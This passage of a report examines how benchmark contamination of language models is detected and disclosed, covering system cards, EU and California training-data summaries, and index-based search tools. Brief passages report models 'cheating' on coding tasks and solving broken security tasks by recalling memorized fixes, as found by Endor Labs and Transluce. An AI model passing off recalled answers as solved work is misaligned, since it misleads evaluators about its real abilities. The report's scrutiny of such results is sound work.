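An outside evaluator could repeat most of this screening without seeing any training data. The gold patches are public, so the evaluator needs only the patches the models write and another model to compare them with the gold patches.

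### CharXiv and MMMU-Pro

Anthropic's check of CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, required access to the training data. Anthropic picked questions with distinctive answers and searched its pretraining data for exact matches. Although it had filtered out the benchmark's images, it found that most of the question-answer pairs were in the data as text.

It then estimated the effect on the score by altering 100 of the questions or their images to change the correct answer. For example, a question about the second-highest line on a chart might become one about the second-lowest. Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on the originals and 85.1% on the altered questions, according to *Section 6*, a summary of that part of the card. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the altered questions.

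Anthropic concludes that contamination probably made no meaningful difference to the CharXiv score. Contamination clearly did not produce most of the score, since a model that had only memorized the answers would have failed the altered questions. But each score has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the comparison could miss inflation of a few points. The altered questions may also have been slightly easier. An outsider who saw only the two scores, and not the search of the training data, might have assumed that the model had never seen the questions.

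Anthropic could not make the same comparison for MMMU-Pro, a test that combines images with questions from many academic subjects. It found that its training data contained a large fraction of the test's images, mainly from textbooks, homework-help sites and collections of documents. Few questions were easy to alter without changing their difficulty, and those few, mostly about charts and figures, did not represent the whole test. Anthropic therefore left the benchmark out of the card. Two months earlier, it had reported that Opus 4.6 scored 73.9% on MMMU-Pro.

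The same summary of the card describes a simpler test for BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% when it could search the web and 24.0% with no tools and no reasoning. The 24.0% may include answers from leaked test questions and facts the model learned from ordinary web pages. Anyone with access to a model can run this test, but it can't separate these two sources.

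### What other system cards disclose

Anthropic's practice varies between system cards. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) has two paragraphs on decontamination and refers readers to the Opus 4.5 card for the method. It reports a score of 99.79% on the 2025 AIME, a high school mathematics competition, and warns that contamination may have inflated the score, but doesn't estimate by how much.

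The Opus 4.6 card also discloses that Anthropic deliberately trained the model on the public puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, but did no training specifically for ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs both tests, measured scores of 94% on ARC-AGI-1 and 69% on ARC-AGI-2, using its private puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 is harder, so the gap doesn't show how much the training helped, but it is useful to know which score followed practice on similar puzzles. A search for copied test questions would not have revealed that practice.

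Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no section on contamination. It reports a score of 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro without the memorization screening Anthropic used in April. For Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the questions and had Claude Opus 5 check transcripts for answers the model had looked up. These measures guard against cheating during the test but not memorization.

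The same card reports that Mythos 5.1 solved 91.3% of 49 research-level mathematics problems without tools. The problems came from the abstracts of papers posted in June 2026, which is also the model's knowledge cutoff. Anthropic warns that some of the abstracts may have been in the training data but says it has not checked. Anthropic had already searched its pretraining data for CharXiv answers, so searching for 49 abstracts should have been feasible.

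Some evidence suggests that memorized fixes remained a problem after Mythos Preview. Endor Labs tested Claude Fable 5 on 200 coding tasks and reports that the model cheated on 38, almost always by recalling the original fix from its training data. Although Endor Labs sells software security products and tested Fable 5 rather than 5.1, its result is a reason to repeat the April screening on later models. Anthropic has since released another version (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

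OpenAI has dealt with part of the problem by creating new tests. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, it built a benchmark of software vulnerabilities in the summer of 2026, which addresses the objection that models had seen older vulnerabilities in training. In a September update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI also clarified which alignment tests it had built after training the model. This is useful because a test that did not exist during training could not have been in the training data, although very similar material could have been.

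Evaluators also need more than an overlap figure to interpret a reported score. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave the model's highest score across all effort settings. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, told the magazine that OpenAI did not always properly explain in the system card how it had run its tests. Picking the best of several settings can raise a score even if the model has never seen the questions, and an overlap figure would not reveal this.

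### Private assurances

A developer may privately assure an evaluator that it did not or will not train on a test. OpenAI, for example, promised Epoch AI not to train on FrontierMath. Such an assurance can be sincere but wrong. The developer might mean that nobody deliberately added the test to the training data, without having searched for copies from the web. It might also have searched only the pretraining data, or only for exact matches.

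An evaluator can make a developer's assurance more useful by asking which datasets the developer searched, when, and what counted as a match, because the answers would show what the search could have missed. But the evaluator would still have to trust the developer's description of the search unless someone independent could examine the data or repeat the search.

### The case for required reporting

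Zhang and colleagues argue that any developer that publishes a score on a public benchmark should also publish its training data or an overlap figure. They compare this to statisticians reporting confidence intervals. Under their proposal, developers could choose how to measure overlap, and outsiders could use recall probes, token probabilities and private tests to look for signs that a figure was wrong.

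They also claim that overlap figures would have shown that exposure contributed significantly to some impressive results. One of their examples is Claude 3.5's performance on security exercises, where the research organization Transluce found that the model had "solved" broken tasks by recalling answers. This claim is too strong, because an overlap figure could have helped evaluators decide where to look but could not have shown how much exposure had raised the score.

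The best argument for requiring developers to report overlap is that voluntary reporting puts those who disclose it at a disadvantage. If one company reports that 30% of a benchmark was in its training data and its competitor reports nothing, readers may trust the competitor's score more, even if the competitor's overlap is higher. Zhang and colleagues tried to persuade developers to adopt a shared protocol, with common benchmarks and software. The companies Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but the effort didn't spread. The researchers attribute this to a lack of incentives for transparency.

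Developers may also worry that revealing what is in their training data could help competitors or people suing them. This is a better reason to withhold the data than to withhold an overlap figure, which reveals little about where the text came from. In the EU, developers already have to publish some information about their data; OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the types and quantities of training data. A more serious objection is the cost of searching trillions of words thoroughly for paraphrases and translations, though exact matching is much cheaper.

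A requirement to report overlap would be more useful if it covered the matching rule, the stages of training searched, and a list of the flagged questions with the model's result on each. Outsiders could then use other models to check whether the flagged questions were unusually easy or hard, which they can't do with a single percentage. Requiring only a percentage could also easily backfire. If developers could choose the matching rule, they could choose one that flags very little. If a regulator set the rule, developers could remove exactly the text it detects and leave paraphrases of the test questions in the training data.

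## Published lists of training data sources

A data manifest covers a model's whole training set, while a developer's overlap figure covers one benchmark. The manifest does not include the text itself. It typically names a few public datasets, describes the other sources in general terms, and gives rough sizes and dates.

A manifest helps answer only one of the four questions about a test item, namely whether it was in the training data. It doesn't show what the model can recall, how much exposure raised the model's score, or how well the model would do on new tasks. Even the evidence of presence is usually indirect, because a manifest describes sources rather than the particular items an evaluator wants to check.

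Publishing a list of training data sources was voluntary until August 2025, when the European Union began requiring one for each new general-purpose AI model. A similar California law took effect in January 2026.

### What the EU template requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what this has to include. The summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. That is useful to evaluators, since post-training data can contain test questions, as Olmo 3's did. Developers have to provide:

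- **Size:** one of three ranges for each kind of data. For text, these are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion.
- **Public datasets:** the name of each large one, meaning that it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind used in training. The others need only a general description.
- **Private datasets:** for data licensed from rights holders, only the fact that licences exist and the kind of data. Developers name other private datasets only if these are publicly known.
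- **Scraped websites:** the crawlers used, the collection period, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content scraped. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
- **User data:** whether the developer trained on conversations with its models or data from its other products.
- **Synthetic data:** the names of any models on the market that generated training data.
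- **Other sources:** a description in prose, for example of material that contractors wrote.

A benchmark is far too small to reach the 3% threshold. A developer that trains on 10 trillion tokens from public text datasets has to name any dataset over 300 billion tokens. A benchmark with 500 questions of 40 words each has about 27,000 tokens, so it would have to be 11 million times larger before the developer had to name it. Even a 50-billion-token collection of mathematics texts would need only a general description.

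Developers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources or list individual works. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the think tank Open Future, criticizes the Commission for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures for the size and composition of datasets. The mix matters to evaluators because a developer may train on some sources several times, and models memorize repeated questions better.

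The template also has no field for reporting whether developers removed test questions. Developers must describe how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content, but not how they otherwise selected their data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues more generally that such laws leave the practices and reasoning behind datasets hidden. The filtering rules are probably the most important of these practices for an evaluator.

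The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, can check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the office does not check whether the developer trained on individual works, so its approval of a summary would not show whether the training data included a particular benchmark.

### A maths benchmark on GitHub and Hugging Face

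Suppose a researcher posts a 500-question maths benchmark on GitHub and puts a copy on Hugging Face. A developer later publishes a manifest that names both domains among its scraped websites. The developer therefore trained on something from each site, and that may have included the benchmark. But both sites are enormous, so the crawler may have missed the benchmark file, or the developer may have removed it as a duplicate, low-quality text or a known test.

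Almost any developer that scrapes the web would have both domains on its list, so finding them there is weak evidence that the developer trained on the file. If 95% of developers that trained on the file would list both domains, and 90% of those that didn't would too, an evaluator who initially put the chance of exposure at 50% should raise it only to 51%.

If the manifest names neither domain, the file could still have reached the training data in other ways:

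| Route into the training data | What the EU summary would have to disclose |
|---|---|
| The developer's own crawler | The domain, if it is in the top 10% by content |
| Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages | The name "Common Crawl", if above the 3% threshold |
| A collection of maths problems downloaded from Hugging Face | The collection's name, if above the threshold |
| A private dataset from a vendor | A general description, unless the dataset is publicly known |
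| Users pasting the questions into a chatbot | That the developer trained on user data, and from which products |
| Another model that reproduced the questions | The name of that model, if it is on the market |

The domain list covers only what the developer scraped or had someone scrape on its behalf. A developer could therefore get every GitHub page it uses from Common Crawl and leave GitHub off the list without breaking the rules.

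### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

The benchmark's author would learn even less from OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, dated September 2, 2026, than from the manifest in the example. OpenAI names one public dataset, Common Crawl, but doesn't say which of the many dated versions it used. It describes the others by type of content, such as reference material, scientific and technical content, and source code.

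The template requires a list of domain names, but OpenAI instead gives categories of website, such as "technical repositories" and "document-hosting and sharing services". GitHub might belong to the first category, but an evaluator can't tell whether OpenAI scraped it. For private datasets, OpenAI discloses only that they span "a diverse set of domains and contexts". It also reports that it and its vendors create data to improve the model on many tasks, including examples of professional work. Some of that data could closely resemble a benchmark of professional tasks, but the description is too general for an evaluator to check.

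OpenAI gives the crawling period as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015. Either the dates refer to when the pages appeared online, or someone else collected the earliest pages. If someone else collected them, some of the scraped data may come from an archive that OpenAI doesn't name in that part of the form.

If the maths benchmark went online in March 2026, then nothing in the summary rules out exposure, and nothing shows that it happened.

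### When a manifest helps

A manifest is most useful when it names a dataset that anyone can download, because evaluators can then search it for test questions. For example, the Pile seems to contain LSAT questions or similar material, so if a developer lists it as a source, evaluators have a specific reason to doubt the model's LSAT score. They still wouldn't know whether the developer had filtered out the relevant passages. Under the EU template, a developer that used only part of a dataset need only describe in general terms how it chose that part. Naming the version of Common Crawl would also help, since evaluators could check whether it includes the page with the benchmark.

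Collection dates are the only part of a manifest that can rule out exposure to test questions, because a model cannot have trained on questions written after its data collection ended. The EU template requires the latest date for all the training data, which avoids the problem of stated cutoffs that cover only the first stage of training. A collection date doesn't rule out exposure to the questions' source material or to older questions that pose the same task.

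This evidence is weaker because OpenAI says only that "some data" was collected no later than August 6, 2026, so other data may have been collected later. For the original GPT-6 Astra, the uncertainty is less than a month, because the model went on the EU market on September 3. But OpenAI also applies its disclosures about the types and quantities of data to all later releases of the model. The Commission requires an update to the summary every six months, or sooner if new data makes a significant difference, so a later release could include newer training data before the summary reflects it. Evaluators should therefore not rely on the August date for those releases.

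Whether a developer trains on user data matters to anyone who has tested a model through a chatbot. OpenAI says it did not train on user interactions with the model but did use data from its other products, which it lists as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI may be distinguishing between the model and the products built on it. A researcher who pasted test questions into ChatGPT without opting out should still assume that OpenAI may have trained on them.

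Lists that name the models used to generate synthetic data can help evaluators identify another possible source of exposure. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. If one of these had memorized a benchmark, it could have reproduced some of the questions in GPT-6 Astra's training data, even if OpenAI had filtered every copy from the web data. Evaluators can run recall probes on the older models to check whether they memorized the benchmark. Islam and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-5.4 could have been a source, but whether it reproduced any questions would depend on what OpenAI asked it to write. OpenAI also used internal and third-party models that it doesn't name, so evaluators can't probe them.

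### How other developers have complied

Large developers were slow to publish summaries. In January 2026, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz) found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, but four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Until then, OpenAI and Google had published only brief descriptions of their data in the reports that accompany their models, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

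Blankvoort and colleagues scored the five documents on up to 242 points, and the results varied widely. On public datasets, Hugging Face's summary for its small model SmolLM3 got 96% for transparency, while Microsoft's summary for Phi-4 got 4%. Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by writing that it follows the laws on personal information.

More summaries appeared as the August 2, 2026 start of enforcement approached. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, although the model had been available since at least February. By early December, AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website by some of the same researchers, listed 80 summaries and another 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. Those 46 included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though some of them may not need their own summary if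 they are versions of another model.

On the lab's scale from A+ to F, summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta mostly got a C or C+ for transparency and between C and D+ for usefulness. The best grades went to smaller developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. These grades don't measure how well a summary helps an evaluator find test questions. For example, Bria AI got a B+ and an A+ for an image model trained on licensed data, even though the template requires very little detail about such data.

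In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the lab reported in August that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most mentioned Common Crawl without giving the version. The manifest in the maths example named GitHub and Hugging Face, so it was more detailed than any the lab had found.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which compares how open AI developers are, has ten indicators for data, including whether developers disclose its size, composition and processing, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026). Shen and colleagues note that the purpose of each disclosure is unclear. A developer could earn credit for disclosing how much text it used without helping anyone find out whether a benchmark was in it.

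The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also contacted developers that had not published a summary. These inquiries may lead to more complete domain lists, but the copyright questions are unlikely to reveal whether developers removed test questions.

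### Confidential documentation under Annex XI

Developers also have to keep technical documentation that the AI Office can request but the public cannot see. Annex XI of the AI Act requires this documentation to state where the training data came from, how many data points it has, and how the developer obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered it.

The Annex XI documentation would be more useful to an evaluator than the public summary, because a good account of the filtering could show whether the developer looked for test questions and what counted as a match. But it is still the developer's own description, and Annex XI doesn't require an overlap figure or the training text. Evaluators outside the AI Office also have no right to read the documentation. Developers of open-source models don't have to produce it unless their models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, but they must still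 publish the summary.

### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 covers generative AI systems released or substantially modified since January 1, 2022 and available to Californians. Civil Code section 3111 lists twelve things a developer must post on its website, including the sources or owners of its datasets, the number of data points (which can be given as a general range), when the data was collected, when the developer first used it, and whether the developer used synthetic data. Systems used only for security or for operating aircraft are exempt, as are defence systems available only to the federal government.

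The law requires developers to disclose whether they cleaned or otherwise modified the data, and for what purpose. This could help evaluators more than anything in the EU template, because a developer that filtered out test questions could report it here. But the law requires only a "high-level summary", which has no standard form. That phrase replaced "a description" after industry opposition.

Shen and colleagues reviewed the first disclosures. OpenAI's short document names broad categories: public data, partner data, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted one similarly brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to Gemini, so an evaluator can't tell which data went into which model. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item on the list, but Shen and colleagues judged even its disclosure too general to protect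 personal data or copyright.

Developers have little incentive to be more specific. The law assigns no agency to enforce it, and penalties under California's unfair competition law are at most $2,500 per violation. A detailed disclosure could also help copyright holders sue. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer might rationally prefer to risk the penalty.

xAI sued in late 2025 to block the law. It argued that being forced to disclose its data violates the US Constitution by taking its trade secrets and compelling it to speak. A federal judge refused to suspend the law in March 2026, finding that xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight First Amendment Institute filed a brief on July 22 supporting greater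 transparency, according to its page *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The law remains in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it.

### Rules written for rights holders

Both laws were written for purposes other than checking test scores. The EU summary is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, especially copyright, although the Commission also mentions researchers who want to study a model's limitations. California's legislators wanted to inform consumers and address concerns about bias, privacy and copyright.

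Copyright holders and evaluators often need to know whether a specific text was in the training data. Benchmark authors may be both, since they usually hold the copyright in questions they wrote. The European Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they scraped and trained on protected works from a domain missing from the published list. A benchmark author could therefore ask about a small website that hosts the test. But developers don't have to answer, and their answer need not identify individual files.

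Shen and colleagues conclude that to check for test questions, evaluators must at least be able to search the training data for a given text, which no current policy requires. They list a description of the developer's data processing as the minimum disclosure for assurance that there is no overlap at all. That seems too little, because a developer could describe its filtering truthfully and still have trained on translated or slightly altered test questions.

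## Searching an index of the training text

A searchable index lets an evaluator who doesn't have the training data check whether a test question occurs in it. The evaluator submits a string and gets back the number of times that exact string occurs, which is useful because models memorize repeated text better. Some indexes also return the documents that contain the string.

Reading trillions of words for every query would take too long, so whoever builds the index sorts the text in advance.

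### How a suffix array counts a string

A suffix is everything from some point in a text to its end. A suffix array puts all the suffixes in alphabetical order and stores the position where each one starts. For the six words "the cat saw the cat run", it looks like this:

| Row | Starts at word | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | cat run |
| 2 | 2 | cat saw the cat run |
| 3 | 6 | run |
| 4 | 3 | saw the cat run |
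| 5 | 4 | the cat run |
| 6 | 1 | the cat saw the cat run |

The array is only the middle column: 5, 2, 6, 3, 4, 1. To count "the cat", a program finds the first and last suffixes that begin with those words. The suffixes are in alphabetical order, so all the matches are next to each other. Here they are in rows 5 and 6, which gives a count of 2.

To find each end of the block, the program checks the middle row, discards the half that cannot contain that end, and repeats. Doubling the length of the text adds one more check, so finding each end in a text of 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 41 checks.

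In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for four public text collections with about 5 trillion tokens in total. Their index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for a position in the text. The index for RedPajama, a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes about 10 terabytes (TB), and a single computer with 128 processors built it in two days. Counting a string takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long the string is. A table of counts for every five-token sequence would take 28 TB for a collection the size of RedPajama and could not count longer sequences.

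*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used much less storage. Its FM-index, a type of index biologists use to search DNA, is a compressed relative of the suffix array. For each suffix in the sorted list, it stores whatever comes just before that suffix in the text. In the example, that gives "the, the, cat, cat, saw" and then nothing, because the last suffix is the whole text. Repeated items end up next to each other, which makes the list easy to compress. The program searches backwards. To count "the cat", it finds the two suffixes that begin with "cat" and checks how many have "the" in front. It can also rebuild the original text from the list, so it does not need a separate copy.

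The resulting index is 44% of the size of the text. Xu and colleagues indexed 45.6 TB of text in 50 days on one computer. The text consisted of the Pile, a filtered web collection called DCLM-baseline, and three Common Crawl archives from early 2025. They estimate that indexing all of Common Crawl, about 1,000 TB, would take 1,200 days on one computer or 19 hours on 1,500. The compression makes queries slower. In DCLM-baseline, counting the occurrences of a 10-character string takes 0.4 seconds, and a 1,000-character string takes 25 seconds.

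### Starting from the model's answer

The training text for a few open models, such as Pythia, came entirely from one of these collections, but most developers also use text that these indexes don't cover. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) indexed everything that Ai2 used to train each of three OLMo models. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, this was 4.6 trillion tokens, including 1.6 billion from post-training.

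OLMoTrace finds the longest passages in the model's response that also occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the passages with the rarest combinations of words, about one for every 20 tokens of the response, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This takes 4.5 seconds for an average response on a machine with 64 processors and 40 TB of fast disks.

An evaluator could use a tool like OLMoTrace to see whether a model's answer to a test question copies a training document, even if the question itself was never in the data. But many matches are weak evidence of copying. In one demonstration, OLMo solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, and OLMoTrace found one line of its working in the post-training data. The line calculated the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, which many solutions to other problems would contain. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn that a matching document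 didn't necessarily cause the model's output.

Small changes to a text can also hide its source. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), renaming the variables in a piece of code leaves only short matches that many documents share, so OLMoTrace no longer ranks the true source first.

### Data Portraits

A developer with private training data is unlikely to want an index that returns documents. *Data Portraits* (Marone and Van Durme, 2023) proposes one that returns only yes or no. It uses a Bloom filter, which is a long row of bits that all start at 0. To store a string, a program uses several formulas to convert it into positions in the row and sets those bits to 1. To look up a string, the program calculates its positions again. If any of those bits is 0, the string was never stored. If all are 1, it probably was, although storing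 other strings may have set the same bits.

Their filter for the Pile takes 27 gigabytes (GB), about 3% of the size of the text, and gives a false "yes" for about one in 1,000 new strings. Reducing that to one in 10,000 would increase the size to 36 GB. To save space, the filter stores only strings that don't overlap (characters 1 to 50 of a document, then 51 to 100, and so on), so the program has to try every starting point in a test question. A copied passage of at least 99 characters always contains a complete stored string, but the filter can miss shorter ones.

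| Tool | Text covered | Storage | Time per query | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infini-gram | RedPajama, 1.4 trillion tokens | 10 TB | Under 0.02 seconds | Count and documents |
| Infini-gram mini | 45.6 TB of web and other text | 20 TB | Up to 25 seconds for 1,000 characters | Count and documents |
| OLMoTrace | 4.6 trillion tokens | 40 TB of disks | 4.5 seconds per response | Matching passages and documents |
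| Data Portraits | The Pile, 0.9 TB | 0.03 TB | Hundredths of a second | Yes or no |

A Bloom filter doesn't show how often a question occurs, whether the answer appears next to it, or whether the match is a benchmark file or a news article that the benchmark quotes. A developer can publish both a filter and a search index. *StarCoder* (2023), which describes an open programming model, offers a 26 GB filter for a quick check and a full search index for following up matches.

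Evaluators with a held-out test can run the filter on their own computer, which is an advantage over an index that somebody else hosts. To search a hosted index, they have to send their questions to the host, much as they do when they test a model through an API.

### One question in five documents

Searching for a whole question at once would miss any copy with a single changed character. Evaluators therefore usually split the question into n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens, and look up each one. Suppose a benchmark contains this question, with the answer 89:

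"A bakery sells muffins in boxes of six. On Monday it sold 14 boxes and 5 single muffins. How many muffins did it sell in total that day?"

The training data contains five related documents:

- A quiz site has the question followed by "Answer: 89".
- A worksheet has the question without the answer.
- A forum post has the question with "Tuesday" instead of "Monday".
- A textbook has a different problem, about a café, that also ends "How many muffins did it sell in total that day?"
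- Another site has a paraphrase: "Muffins at a bakery come six to a box. If it sells 14 boxes and 5 loose muffins on Monday, what is the total number of muffins sold?"

The question has 28 words and so contains 21 eight-word runs. This table shows the share of its runs that each document contains, ignoring punctuation and capital letters:

| Document | n = 5 | n = 8 | n = 13 | n = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
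| Quiz site | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Worksheet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Tuesday" copy | 79% | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Café problem | 25% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Paraphrase | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The quiz site and the worksheet get the same result because the search covers only the question. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to read the documents or search for the question and answer as one string. The combined search would miss the quiz site if the answer there were worded "The answer is 89 muffins".

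With n = 8, an evaluator who flags any match will wrongly flag the café problem. Requiring half of the runs to match avoids this false alarm and still catches the "Tuesday" copy, but requiring 80% misses the copy. With n = 13, flagging any match catches the copy without flagging the café problem. With n = 20, the search misses the copy altogether.

None of these settings finds the paraphrase, because the longest run of words it shares with the original is "14 boxes and 5". A search for four-word runs would find it, but would also match every page that contains "in total that day".

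### Choosing n and the threshold

Small changes in n can greatly change the share of real training documents flagged as contaminated. In one analysis in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024), that share fell from 3.48% with n = 9 to 1.32% with n = 10 and 0.54% with n = 11. These figures don't show which setting was best, because some of the documents no longer flagged at higher n may have contained real test questions.

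Multiple-choice tests are especially prone to false alarms. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two unrelated algebra questions from MMLU. Each asks whether two statements are true, so both have the same four answer options, and those options alone are enough to produce a match.

Developers have found ways to reduce false alarms without making n much larger. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes removing very common words and standard exam instructions before the search and ignoring any run that also appears in the benchmark's own training questions. The developers of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, gave more weight to rare runs and required short questions to match more closely than long ones. They acknowledge that their search cannot find paraphrases or translations.

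Singh and colleagues suggest judging these settings instead by how flagged questions relate to models' scores. They compared matching methods on 13 benchmarks and seven models, and concluded that contamination may have affected scores much more than recent developer reports suggested. But a setting chosen this way is less useful for measuring whether questions are in the training data, because a question can be there without affecting the score.

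### What infini-gram mini found

Xu and colleagues used their index to check 24 benchmarks, taking at most 1,000 questions from each. They split each question into 50-character strings, one starting at each word, and looked up every string. They called a question "dirty" if at least 80% of its strings occurred somewhere in the collection, and "suspicious" if between 20% and 80% did. These are some of the dirty rates:

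| Benchmark | The Pile (2020) | DCLM-baseline (2022) | Common Crawl (January 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| MMLU | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| GSM8K | 0.0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| GPQA | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| MBPP | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

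The threshold also affects the reported rate here. For BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, 1.4% of questions were dirty in the January 2025 crawl and another 35.7% were suspicious, so lowering the threshold from 80% to 20% would raise the reported rate to about 37%.

Several of the rates show less than they seem to. For reading-comprehension tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passages, not the questions. SQuAD's 40.1% therefore shows that many of its Wikipedia passages are in DCLM-baseline, but not that any of its questions are. Many of the GSM8K matches came from a Hugging Face dataset that pairs the questions with deliberately wrong solutions to test whether models can spot errors. A model trained on that dataset would have seen the questions but not the right answers.

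The low rate for SWE-bench Verified is not very reassuring, because OpenAI found that some models could reproduce fixes from it. Xu and colleagues searched only for the problem descriptions, but a model could have learned a fix from the project's code.

They also used GPT-4o-mini to classify the text around one match for each dirty question. In DCLM-baseline, it classified 82.6% of matches as containing the exact question and answer, 2.1% as containing the answer in different words, 10.9% as containing only the question, and 1% as false alarms. The question-only share was higher in the January 2025 crawl, at 30.2%. But they gave GPT-4o-mini only about 400 characters on either side of the match, so it would have missed an answer key at the end of a long page.

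Xu and colleagues also run a website that reports these rates. They plan to add new crawls, and anyone can submit a benchmark. Benchmark authors can use the site to find out whether their questions have spread online, but it can't show whether a particular developer trained on those pages or filtered them out.

### Paraphrases and translations

Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model could train on reworded versions of an entire test without a string search detecting them. They had a language model reword the test questions, so that "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day" became "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". If a string search still detected a question, the language model reworded it again. Training on the reworded questions raised the accuracy of one small model, Llama 2 13B, from 28.7% to 95.3% on the original GSM8K questions and from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU.

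In a later comparison, a search for runs of ten words found none of the paraphrases. That result was almost inevitable because the researchers had already discarded versions that such a search could detect. The experiment shows that copies the search can't detect can raise scores, but it doesn't measure how many of the paraphrases in ordinary training data a search would miss. The researchers also trained the models on the reworded questions for 16 passes, far more exposure than a stray web page would give.

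Translation removes nearly all matching strings except numbers, names and formulas. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four small models on English material plus varying amounts of the MMLU test translated into Arabic. With the whole translated test included, accuracy on the English version rose in all four:

| Model | No Arabic test questions | All Arabic test questions |
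|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0% | 28.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3% | 58.1% |

Exposure may not explain all of the gains. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that the models that saw Arabic questions also trained on more text overall. Gemma initially scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions.

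The researchers tested the finished models with option guessing and Min-K%++ rather than searching the training text, where an English string search would have found very little of the Arabic. Min-K%++ did no better than chance on MMLU, and option guessing gave a strong signal mainly for Llama. An evaluator who can't find a translated test in the training data therefore can't rely on these methods to detect it in the model.

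Developers now also translate training data in bulk. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) describes a trillion-token collection of translated text in 36 languages. If filtering before translation misses a document with a test question, the collection may contain that question in dozens of languages, and an English search won't find the translations.

An evaluator can translate the benchmark and search for that, but two translators rarely choose the same words for a whole sentence.

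### Searching by meaning

Semantic search can find some paraphrases and translations of test questions. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The evaluator does the same for each test question and retrieves the passages with the closest lists.

Similar passages are not always duplicates, and the best cutoff varies by subject. Yang and colleagues found that a similarity threshold of 0.8 worked for algebra questions but missed paraphrased sociology questions, while 0.4 produced many false alarms in algebra. They therefore used the search only to find candidates and had GPT-4 judge whether each was the same question. On test pairs from MMLU, this combination scored between 0.94 and 1, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Half of those pairs were random, though, whereas a real search returns many similar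 passages that aren't duplicates.

Spiesberger and colleagues used the same approach on Olmo 3's data. Together, all the string filters they tried would have removed only 10.9% of the semantic duplicates they found for CodeForces and 0.6% of those for MBPP.

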